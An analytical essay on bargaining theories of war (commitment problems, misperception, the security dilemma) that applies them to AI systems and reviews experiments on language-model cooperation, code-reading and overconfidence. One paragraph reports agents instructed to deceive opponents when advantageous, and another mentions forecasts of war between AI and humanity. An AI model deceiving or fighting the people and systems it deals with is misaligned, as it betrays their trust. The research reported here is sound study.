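Powell also thought that researchers had paid too much attention to private information. Private information often explains long wars poorly, since fighting should fairly soon reveal who is stronger and more determined. A commitment problem can last for as long as neither side can disarm the other or bind itself.

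He added a separate mechanism, the cost of keeping the peace. A state may have to spend on deterrence in every period to prevent an attack on the status quo. If this costs 0.06 per period and δ is 0.9, the discounted total is 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6. A war that cost 0.5 and was certain to remove the threat would be cheaper.

### When the stake cannot be divided

Fearon's third explanation for war was that some stakes cannot be divided. His examples were abortion in domestic politics and the choice of a prince for the Spanish throne, but he found neither wholly convincing. States usually bargain over several issues at once, so a state that concedes one issue can be compensated on another. They could also take turns or draw lots. Fearon thought that when an issue does seem indivisible, domestic politics is usually the reason.

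Powell argued that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem. Suppose two states each value a holy city at 1 but cannot divide it. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1 from the fighting, so war is worth 0.4 to each. A coin toss for the city is worth 0.5 to each, so both should prefer it. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and can still expect 0.4 from fighting. Unless something holds the loser to the result, the toss cannot prevent a war, and both sides know this in advance.

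The loser of the lottery would accept the result without enforcement if it expected war to do it more damage than its chance of winning was worth. With even odds, the damage would have to exceed half the value of the stake. Otherwise, the two sides need a way to commit to the result, as they do for any bargain that one of them will want to break.

### How AI might make commitment harder

Several features of AI systems could make these problems worse, although most of them also ease the problems in some ways. The most obvious is rapid growth in capabilities, on which Goldstein's forecast of war between AI and humanity partly rests. If one side's chance of winning can rise from 30 to 70 percent before the sides can make many concessions, Fearon's condition for preventive war is easily met. Negotiating more often would not help much, because less of the stake can change hands in a shorter period.

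Patience would also make preventive war more likely. An AI system that expected to operate indefinitely might care more about the distant future than a politician does. In the table's small-shift example, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 turns peace into war because B gives more weight to the later periods in which it will be weaker. Elsewhere in game theory, patience usually helps cooperation by making future punishment matter more.

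Copying can change the balance of power very quickly. If an AI system's strength lies in its software, its owner could run more copies as soon as enough hardware became available, and a thief could acquire a rival's strength by stealing a file. But copying also makes Fearon's compensation easier. A leading developer could give its rival the same system, which is simpler than finding a province of equal value. This only works if the rival has the hardware to run the system and does not then pull ahead.

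In a conflict fought through computer networks, an attacker may have found a security flaw that it can exploit only until the defender repairs it. The attacker then has a reason to strike early and to keep the flaw secret during negotiations. If the attack could also disable the defender's means of responding, p_f would be high and p_s low. Backup copies that the attacker could not reach would narrow the gap, so ease of copying could offset some of the advantage of striking first.

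### Programs that read each other

Software might also allow commitments that states cannot make. The idea applies to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. A contest with a large enough first-strike advantage has the same structure.

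In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that each player submit a program that reads the other's program before choosing, much like DiGiovanni and Clifton's disclosure devices. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe his simplest example, CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. If one player switches to a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. But CliqueBot, like the simplest disclosure devices, punishes programs that differ only in wording.

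DupocBot avoids this by searching all mathematical proofs up to a certain length and cooperating only if one of them shows that its opponent will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each copy seems to need a proof about the other that depends on a proof about itself, and so on without end. An opponent cannot exploit DupocBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

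A program of this kind could solve the preventive war problem in principle. A could hand control of its demands to a program that never takes more than 0.3 of the stake, however strong A becomes, and B could read the program to check. But B would also have to know that A could not later replace the program or build another system that ignores it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) identifies two general difficulties with commitments through code. The other side may not be able to inspect all of the code, and the code's owner may change it after the inspection. The second is especially serious here, because A's temptation to change the program grows with A's power.

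Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs can read each other only in part. In their model, a program receives a set of probabilities for what its opponent's program might be. If these always identify the opponent exactly, the result is Tennenholtz's game, and if they reveal nothing, it is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In experiments with prisoner's dilemmas, greater transparency increased how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation in simulated populations where the more successful programs spread. Partial inspection may therefore be useful, but the programs in this model were short and formally specified, and it is much harder to prove how a large neural network will behave from its weights.

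### What language models have done so far

Language models can read simple strategic programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent when they scrambled all the names in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. An error rate of 12 to 16 percent would be alarming in judging whether a rival was about to attack. It is also much harder to predict whether a rival will keep a bargain once it has become stronger than whether a program will cooperate with a harmless opponent.

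The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, write programs to play against each other. Each agent rewrote its program ten times and could see its opponent's previous version. Some agents were told to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it was advantageous. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation in which successful types spread, honest agents and deceptive agents could each form a stable population in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their score displaced the other types.

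These programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and then relied more on their opponents' past behavior. That works in a repeated game, where a cheated player can retaliate, but it would not help Fearon's gunslingers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also assumed that all code was visible and did not use formal proofs, so they did not test the kind of verified commitment that DupocBot makes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs, which avoids the need for proofs but gives up their guarantee.

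Outside enforcement has had clearer effects. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting at the others' expense. The models consistently defected when they played a game once and could not make commitments. *CoopEval* then compared four remedies: repeated play with the same partner, repeated play with changing partners whose records were visible, a mediator that could play on the models' behalf, and contracts that required payments for certain moves.

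Contracts and mediators worked best among the capable models, and the cooperation that came from repeated play fell sharply when partners changed. A contract can make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 points and the cooperator gets none. If a contract makes the defector transfer 2 points to the cooperator, the defector keeps only 1, less than the 2 points a player gets for cooperating with a cooperator.

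The models also gave self-interested reasons for most of their decisions, so their cooperation did not depend on goodwill. But both remedies rely on a third party, which the gunslingers lack. Someone has to collect the 2 points, and the players must trust the mediator to follow its published plan. *Conditional Recall* warns that a mediator may have interests of its own.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) examined a situation closer to a promise between rivals, in which one side has to act before the other does its part. Two copies of the same model moved across a board of coloured squares, spending a chip of the matching colour on each move. A player got 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. Each player had two green chips, and the rest were all red for one player and all blue for the other. In one version,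 a player could promise to spend its own chips on some of its partner's later moves, but could break the promise when the time came.

The researchers let the players negotiate a contract before the game started. In one form, a separate language model turned the agreement into a list of payments, which the game made automatically. A player who could not make a promised payment received a score of zero immediately. In another form, a judge model reread the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. A third form let players promise each other some of the points for reaching the goal.

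Wyse and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, on 80 boards and found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. Without contracts, the models did poorly on boards where one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. These boards gave the stronger player little reason to cooperate unless the weaker one could credibly promise it a share of the gains. The researchers also note that developers can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may not last long enough to have a reputation worth protecting. That makes enforcement more important for agents than for states, which usually expect to deal with each other again. In the experiment, however, the board fixed the players' relative strength, and neither could escape the contract by overpowering the judge, as a rising power might.

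## Misperception and overconfidence

In the models so far, both sides reason correctly from what they know. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, regard doubts about whether real decision-makers do this as the major challenge to bargaining theory. People tend to overrate their chances of winning, for example, and this error is easy to add to the models.

### How much error it takes

Let p be A's true chance of winning, and suppose that A overrates its own chance by e_A and B overrates its own by e_B. A then believes that war is worth p + e_A − c_A and refuses any smaller share. B believes that war is worth 1 − p + e_B − c_B, so it will not let A have more than p − e_B + c_B. No division satisfies both, and the bargaining range vanishes, when:

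e_A + e_B > c_A + c_B

In Fearon's 100-dollar game, war costs each player 20 dollars, so overconfidence rules out a deal only if the players' overestimates of their chances of winning add up to more than 40 percentage points. Suppose the odds are even. If each player puts its chance at 65 percent, each expects war to be worth 45 dollars, so both would still accept an equal split. If each puts its chance at 75 percent, each wants at least 55 dollars and no deal is possible. One player's error can also be enough to prevent a deal. If A puts its chance at 95 percent and B judges the odds correctly, A wants at least 75 dollars and B at least 30, which together exceed the 100 dollars available.

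Errors about the cost of war matter too, because the players act on the costs they expect. If each expects war to cost 5 dollars instead of 20, the bargaining range disappears when they overestimate their chances of winning by a combined total of only 0.1.

A much smaller error can cause a war while a bargaining range still exists. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, puts its chance of winning at 55 percent and assumes that B agrees. A expects B to value war at 45 − 20 = 25 dollars, so it demands just under 75. B knows that the odds are even and values war at 30 dollars, so it fights. Both would have preferred any split that gave A between 35 and 70 dollars to war. They fought because A overestimated its chance by five points and failed to see that B might disagree with its estimate.

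### Errors about strength and errors about intentions

Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) distinguishes errors about other states' capabilities from errors about their intentions, and covers errors about third states as well as the adversary. Levy does not treat a state's view of its own forces as a separate category, because military strength is always relative to another state's.

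An error about capability is an error about p, the probability of winning. A state that underrates its rival's army may attack, or make threats that fail. An error about intentions concerns what the rival wants and how much it is willing to suffer to get it. A state that overrates a rival's hostility may start an arms race or strike first, and one that underrates it may neglect to arm or to deter. The two kinds of error are hard to separate in practice because, as Levy points out, whether a state prefers war depends partly on its chance of winning.

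Levy tentatively concluded that misperception is often an important cause of war, but he explained why this is hard to prove. If A wrongly thinks B is hostile and arms against it, B may become hostile in response, and A's belief then looks correct, so a historian has to decide at what date to judge it. Even if a leader who struck first had exaggerated the danger, the crisis could have caused both the exaggeration and the strike, in which case correcting the belief might not have prevented the war.

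The political scientist Robert Jervis studied where such errors come from. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he observed that an actor has to form an image of others to predict what they will do, and that this image then shapes how the actor reads new evidence. He described several resulting errors in his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Leaders fit ambiguous reports to what they already believe. They rely too much on dramatic events they lived through, such as the last war. They see a rival's behaviour as more planned and centralised than it is, and they overestimate how much it responds to their own actions.

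Jervis did not consider all of this irrational, because nobody can interpret an ambiguous report without prior beliefs, and scientists also hold on to a good theory when a single result contradicts it. He doubted that people generally see what they wish to see, but later psychologists gave more weight to wishful thinking.

### Do biases favour hawks?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in 2007, and at greater length in *Hawkish Biases* (2009), that known biases mostly push leaders towards conflict. By "hawkish" they mean inclined to suspicion, hostility and aggression during a conflict, and less trusting and cooperative when the parties try to resolve it. They contend that if a leader hears advice from a hawk and a dove, biases will make the hawk's case more persuasive than it deserves to be.

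Their list begins with positive illusions, which include inflated views of one's own abilities and control over events. In one study, small-business founders typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, when the actual rate was about one in three. People also seem to neglect their competitors' skills. Professional financial analysts were as overconfident about their own field as students were, so expertise does not reliably prevent overconfidence. In another study, overconfident negotiators made fewer concessions and reached deadlock more often than realistic ones.

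The fundamental attribution error, another bias on the list, is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. Jones and Harris (1967) asked people to judge a writer's real opinion of Fidel Castro from a short essay. Readers inferred that the writer of a pro-Castro essay liked Castro, even when they knew the writer had been told which side to take. The error reverses when people we dislike behave well. Daniel Heradstveit interviewed political activists in five Middle Eastern countries and found that they attributed an adversary's hostile acts to its nature but its friendly acts to circumstances. Hawks who reason this way will see their view confirmed whether or not the adversary yields.

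People also overestimate how obvious their own intentions are to others, so a government that means no harm may not see that it looks threatening. They value a proposal less when a rival makes it. The remaining biases, which concern losses and certainty, make concessions harder to accept.

In a *Foreign Policy* debate on the original article, the journalist Matthew Continetti objected that doves show the same biases just as often. According to Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007), his example was the attribution error, since doves can take a rival's docility at face value just as hawks take hostility at face value. Heradstveit's interviews partly undercut this objection, because people who already distrust a rival do not take its docility at face value. But the same research suggests that people excuse the hostile acts of those they like, so the attribution error should favour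 hawks when the two sides are enemies and doves when they are friends.

A list of biases also cannot show how strong each one is, and six weak biases towards war might matter less than one strong reluctance to act. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that their evidence comes from experiments that did not involve conflict, and that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. They offer their list as hypotheses for historians to check. They also grant that hawks are sometimes right, and that more politicians in the 1930s should have attributed Hitler's actions to his character.

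### Overconfidence in a wargame

Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2006), in *Overconfidence in Wargames*, tested for a direct link between optimism and attack. As Kahneman and Renshon describe the experiment, students and other people from the Cambridge, Massachusetts, area each led a fictional country. Before the game, they ranked themselves against the other players. In each of six rounds, they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and they divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash. The researchers paid them to take part and told them they would get a bonus if they won.

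Players generally expected to do better than they did, and those who made unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident. This effect was statistically significant only among men. The researchers did not make some players more confident than others, so the result does not prove that confidence caused the attacks. Players who already meant to attack might have ranked themselves higher for that reason, or a taste for competition might have produced both. The players were also not officials accountable for a real war.

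### When overconfidence pays

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) offers a model of why evolution might have preserved overconfidence even if it leads to harmful fights. Two individuals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger wins the resource. Each claims the resource if it believes it is the stronger, but it perceives its opponent's strength imperfectly. Johnson and Fowler found that overconfident individuals do best when the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from a fight.

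For example, suppose the resource is worth 10 units and an individual suffers 2 units of harm if it fights. The individual is probably weaker than its opponent and has a 20 percent chance of winning a fight, but the opponent has a 30 percent chance of not making a claim. Claiming the resource is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (0.2 × 10 − 2) = 3 on average. An individual with an accurate view of its strength holds back and gets nothing, while an overconfident one makes the claim. If a fight does 20 units of harm instead, the same claim is worth −9.6 on average, and the overconfident individual does far worse than the accurate one.

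*Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011) reached a similar result with a simulation of competing states. Overconfident states came to dominate because they attempted more conquests and were more likely to gang up on weak neighbours. When states attacked only if they seemed to have an overwhelming advantage, unbiased states passed up many wars they would probably have won.

In both models, overconfidence makes up for a crude decision rule. The individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model compare strengths but ignore the value of the resource and the harm a fight would do them. An individual that weighed these as well could claim a resource only when the expected gain outweighed the expected harm, without any false belief about itself. The models may therefore explain why animals and people became overconfident, but they do not show that a careful reasoner would benefit from overconfidence.

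### Telling bias from private information

In many wars both sides expected to win, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because rational actors with private information can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, B had a 20 percent chance of being strong, and A correctly put its own chance of winning at 62 percent. A made a demand that only a strong B would refuse, so it fought only strong opponents and won only 30 percent of its wars. A historian who studied only those wars would think A had overestimated its chances by 32 percentage points, although A's estimate was accurate across all its disputes.

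Levy cites a count by Singer and Small that states starting interstate wars since 1816 lost 30 to 35 percent of them. This does not establish overconfidence, because a state that starts wars whenever it has a two-thirds chance of winning will lose about a third of them.

Laboratory evidence avoids this selection problem, but some of the most familiar findings have another weakness. Kahneman and Renshon mention a survey in which 94 percent of university professors considered themselves better teachers than the average at their institution, and call this a statistical impossibility. That is true if "average" means the median, but 94 percent of teachers can be better than the mean if a few are very bad.

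A large majority of people can rationally believe that they are probably better than the median, as Benoît and Dubra (2011) showed in *Apparent Overconfidence*. Suppose half of all drivers never crash and the other half have a 40 percent chance of crashing in a year. After a year, 80 percent of drivers have not crashed, and each of them should estimate a 62.5 percent chance of being in the safe half. The drivers who crashed know they are not in the safe half, so the average estimate across all drivers is still 50 percent.

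A better test is to ask every contestant beforehand for their probability of winning, including in contests that nobody found worth fighting, and compare the average estimate with the share of contestants who win. That share is always one half in two-sided contests without draws. Private information can make one contestant too optimistic and another too pessimistic, but it should not raise the average over many contests.

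### Experts who disagree about the same facts

Fearon noted that Blainey's explanation for war, which others read as rationalist, is not rationalist by Fearon's strict definition of rationality, because Blainey attributed optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact." The definition also rules out disagreement between analysts who have the same information, though Fearon found such disagreement entirely plausible.

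Jonathan Kirshner replied in *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000) that experts with the same facts routinely disagree. If every such disagreement involved a lapse of reason, few experts in any field would be rational. Wars are also rare and differ from one another, so past cases often cannot settle which of two competent generals is right.

One way to represent this is to let the two sides start from different priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence. Game theorists usually assume that rational players have the same priors. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that such players cannot hold different estimates if each knows the other's estimate. Smith and Stam (2006) defended their earlier model, which drops this assumption. In it, two nations have different priors about who would win if they fought to a decisive conclusion, and this difference can cause war.

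Suppose A and B each start out believing they have a 70 percent chance of winning a war that would cost each side 0.1. Their estimates add up to 1.4, so there is no bargaining range. They fight, and A loses a battle. Both know that such a defeat is twice as likely if A is going to lose the war as if it is going to win.

| A's defeats so far | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Sum | Bargaining range? |
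|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 1.40 | No |
| 1 | 54% | 82% | 1.36 | No |
| 2 | 37% | 90% | 1.27 | No |
| 3 | 23% | 95% | 1.17 | Yes |

Both sides learn correctly from every battle, but their estimates become close enough for a settlement only after three defeats. Neither changes its mind just because the other disagrees, since each thinks the other's initial beliefs were wrong.

Fey and Ramsay argued that assuming different priors is an unnecessary departure from convention, because models with common priors can produce similar disagreements. Even with a common prior, public news can make two sides disagree more about who would win. For example, if B's army retreats and only B knows that the retreat is a trap, both sides become more confident of winning.

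If the two sides disagree because of private information, inspectors can help by revealing it. But if their priors differ, they can read the same inspection report and still each expect to win. DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme for conditional disclosure assumes common priors, so it offers no guarantee in that case.

### The Iraq War of 2003

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) examined the American invasion of Iraq and found bargaining theory useful but inadequate. There was a real commitment problem, because Saddam Hussein could not bind himself never to develop weapons of mass destruction. But Lake did not think private information was an important obstacle to a deal. He blamed "self-deluding beliefs" in both Washington and Baghdad. The Bush administration regarded Saddam as uniquely evil, so no promise from him would have satisfied it. Saddam had several audiences to consider,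 and Lake argues that he kept the state of his weapons programmes uncertain to deter Iran and a potentially rebellious Shia majority.

Debs and Monteiro answered in *Known Unknowns* that a strictly rationalist theory can account for the war. In their model, a state's investment in weapons changes the balance of power only after a delay, and its rival cannot be sure whether the state is investing. The rival may attack during the delay if it expects that war would do it little harm and would probably remove the threat. A rational state can therefore mistakenly attack a country that has no weapons programme without misjudging the evidence.

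Lake replied on the political science blog The Duck of Minerva that practically everyone in the administration had been convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons, so it had not been uncertain at all. Debs and Monteiro's model also requires the attacker to judge the costs and effectiveness of war, and Lake thought the administration had done this badly. It counted the removal of Saddam as success and did not consider the anarchy that might follow or the cost of governing the country.

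The argument about costs is harder for a rationalist to answer. Iraq's weapons programmes were secret, so a reasonable government could have been wrong about them. Saddam was not hiding the likely cost of an occupation, and Washington could have studied it before the invasion. But Lake also suspected the omission was deliberate, because a realistic estimate would have reduced public support for the war. If so, the administration misled the public about the costs but may not have been mistaken about them itself, and the explanation lies in domestic politics.

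### How well language models judge their own chances

Researchers can collect estimates from both sides of many contests between language models, which they cannot do for historical wars. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, did this with ten models in 60 three-round policy debates. Each debater privately rated its chance of winning as the debate went on. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides claimed at least a 75 percent chance.

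Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate identical copies of themselves, and in one version told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent. The last two columns of the table show the average ratings converted into e_A + e_B.

| Debaters | Confidence at start | Confidence at end | e_A + e_B at start | e_A + e_B at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the main debates | 72.9% | 83% | 0.46 | 0.66 |
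| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Copies told that the odds were even | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0 | 0.14 |

In the 100-dollar game, the bargaining range disappears above 0.4. Players as confident as the models in the main debates could not have settled even at the start. The copies could have settled at the start but not at the end, so in their case communication made agreement harder. Each copy favoured its own side. If they had shared a mistaken view of which side had the better case, one debater's overestimate would have cancelled the other's underestimate. A debate is very different from a war, though, and a model that states high confidence might not risk anything on it.

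There is some evidence that models act on such numbers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks and to decide which tasks to attempt when failure carried a penalty. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell better than chance which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were not generally better at making this distinction, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates, much like those of the actor in the bargaining model above, which correctly calculates the value of war from an inflated chance of winning.

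*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found an even larger gap. Some agents that succeeded at 22 percent of their tasks predicted success 77 percent of the time. These two studies are less directly relevant to war than the debates, because they measured confidence in performing a task rather than in beating an opponent. An AI system that overrates AI systems in general might overrate its rival just as much, and so still estimate its odds of winning about correctly.

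Other results suggest ways to reduce e_A + e_B. Some of the models Barkan and colleagues tested became less overconfident and made better decisions after seeing their own failures. In the 2026 study, agents judged their chances most accurately when the researchers told them to look for bugs in the work. A government or company could similarly use a separate system to argue that its war plan would fail.

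Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that rewarding only correct answers in reinforcement learning makes a model's confidence less accurate. They added a penalty equal to the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence receives a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.36 at 60 percent confidence. Models trained this way judged their own accuracy much better without answering fewer questions correctly.

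These experiments all used models from early 2026 or before, so the size of the errors may have changed. Developers might also have a strategic reason not to remove them. If B thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning the 100-dollar game and A knows that the odds are even, B will not accept less than 55 dollars, but A will accept as little as 30. They can still make a deal, and B gets more than half the pot because it is overconfident. A developer that corrects its own system's overconfidence makes war less likely, but may get worse terms from a rival that does not.

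## The spiral model and misread intentions

Rivals can judge the odds of a war correctly and still fight because each misjudges what the other wants. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that this mistake is easy to make because of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Homeowners can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors. But Britain before 1914 needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, and any such navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whether or not Britain meant to.

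### How a spiral develops

Suppose A builds warships only to protect itself. B can see the ships but not the motive, so it suspects that A is planning an attack and builds ships of its own. A knows that it meant no harm and assumes that B knows this too, so it sees no innocent reason for B's ships. It takes them as proof that B was hostile all along and builds more ships in response.

Jervis found this reasoning in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty, and quoted the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that logic, a Soviet objection to NATO was evidence of Soviet aggression. Jervis thought détente occurred in the 1970s partly because most American decision-makers had begun to accept that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack.

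The spiral is partly rational. B cannot be sure that A is peaceful, so some caution is reasonable. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. A's failure to see how its ships look to B then makes the spiral worse.

### When the opponent really is aggressive

In his 1976 book, Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which the opponent does want to expand, sees restraint as weakness and demands more. The two models imply opposite responses to the same behaviour. If B is arming out of fear, A should reassure it, but if B is arming to attack, A should arm too and make its resolve clear.

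A state can therefore make mistakes because it knows about spirals. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to think that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Jervis judged that their policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but that against Hitler it "helped destroy Europe." He thought France may have made the opposite mistake in the 1920s by demanding so much security that it risked provoking hostility.

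### A game for actors who want only safety

The simplest model of a spiral is a game in which both sides like peace best. Jervis took it from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but who get no stag if one of them runs off after a rabbit. In a version with two armed rivals, each chooses to hold back or to attack:

| | The other holds back | The other attacks |
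|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 4 | 0 |
| You attack | 3 | 2 |

Let q be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 4q on average, and attacking is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Holding back is at least as good when:

4q ≥ 2 + q, which means q ≥ 2/3

An actor that is 60 percent confident that the other will hold back expects a payoff of 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from attacking. It therefore attacks, even though it prefers peace to any gain from aggression. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are both stable, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

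The required confidence is higher than it looks, because A has to consider what B thinks of A. Suppose A is 80 percent sure that B wants only safety and 80 percent sure that, if so, B trusts A enough to hold back. The chance that B holds back is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent, which is too low.

With the same threshold, a misreading can lead A to attack when it would otherwise have held back. Suppose A is 70 percent sure B is peaceful, which is enough for it to hold back, and then B arms. A hostile B would certainly have armed. If A understands that a peaceful but frightened B would have armed 90 percent of the time, its confidence falls only to 0.63/0.93, or 68 percent, and it still holds back. But if A thinks B has nothing to fear, it may believe a peaceful B would have armed only 10 percent of the time. Its confidence then falls to 0.07/0.37, or 19 percent, and it attacks.

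### What makes the dilemma severe

Jervis examined how each payoff affects the chance of cooperation. In this game, the effects are as follows:

| Change to the game | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Being attacked is worth 1 instead of 0 | 50% |
| Mutual attack is worth 1 instead of 2 | 50% |
| Mutual restraint is worth 6 instead of 4 | 40% |
| Attacking a restrained opponent is worth 3.5 instead of 3 | 80% |

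Jervis thought that states get caught in the security dilemma mainly because they fear being attacked while holding back. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait for clear evidence before it responds. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about disturbances in Europe because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and could not wait for an aggressor to reveal itself, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs.

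He then identified two conditions that determine how much one state's efforts to make itself safer endanger another. The first is whether attacking is easier than defending. This affects arms races because it changes how much a state must spend to offset its rival's forces. Suppose A spends 100 million dollars on forces that could attack B, and B can offset them for 50 million. If B's forces threaten A in turn, A can offset those for 25 million, and so on, for a total of less than 200 million. If it instead takes 1.20 dollars to offset each dollar, every response is larger than the one before. An advantage for the attacker also gives states a reason to strike first in a crisis.

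Beliefs about the advantage of attacking first matter even when they are wrong. European leaders in 1914 mistakenly believed in attacking first, so their armies rushed at each other when the war began, even though trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Naval commanders knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications made it hopeless to attack an enemy's harbours, so their navies prepared to defend themselves.

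The second condition is whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they do, a peaceful state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and its choice of weapons is evidence of its aims. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, since a state that wants only safety must then arm as an aggressor would.

### Why reassurance might fail

Fearon did not think that a spiral fully explained war. Suppose A arms, and B becomes so insecure that it attacks. If A foresaw the attack, we still need to know why it armed instead of striking a bargain. If A did not foresee it, we need to know why the two sides could not correct A's mistake by signalling to each other. A promise of peace would not be convincing, because an aggressor could make the same promise, but a peaceful state might be able to prove its intentions by doing something that an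 aggressor would not.

Kydd's central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out the model in detail. Each player is either benign, with preferences like those in the stag hunt, or hostile, meaning it would most like to attack an opponent that holds back. Each knows its own type but not the other's. They play two rounds, and the stakes of the first can be smaller or larger than those of the second.

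The game above can illustrate the model. A hostile player gets 4 for attacking a restrained opponent and 3 for mutual restraint, and its other payoffs are the same as a benign player's. Suppose each side thinks the other has a 40 percent chance of being benign, so a benign player would attack if they played only once. Now suppose they first play a round for a fraction of the stakes, and each treats the other's restraint in that round as proof that it is benign. The table gives each player's expected total payoff over both rounds, with the better choice in bold.

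| First-round stakes | Benign: hold back | Benign: attack | Hostile: hold back | Hostile: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **3.12** | 2.48 | **3.04** | 2.56 |
| 0.75 | **4.0** | 3.8 | 3.7 | **4.1** |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | **5.6** | 4.6 | **6.2** |

Restraint in the first round identifies a benign player only if the stakes of that round are between 0.5 and 1. Below that range, a hostile player also holds back, because it gives up little to win trust that it can exploit later. Above it, even a benign player does not dare to hold back. With less initial trust, the range is lower and narrower, but it never disappears. If each side thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the other is benign, the range is about 0.22 to 0.29.

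*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies this reasoning to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Similarly, Jervis had earlier recommended breaking a large deal into a series of small ones so that neither side loses much if the other cheats.

The model partly answers Fearon's question. Reassurance can fail if the rivals have no dispute of the right size for a first round, or if the danger is too urgent to allow one. But the model implies that two rational, peaceful states can usually escape a spiral if they have time. Offensive realists disagree. They argue that no state can be confident about another's intentions, so all must assume the worst.

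Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model with 321 people, almost all undergraduates. They paired players at random, told each player their own type and the odds that their partner was benign, and paid them according to the results. As the model predicts, benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Benign players sent less than 60 percent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest, so costly signals were indeed more informative.

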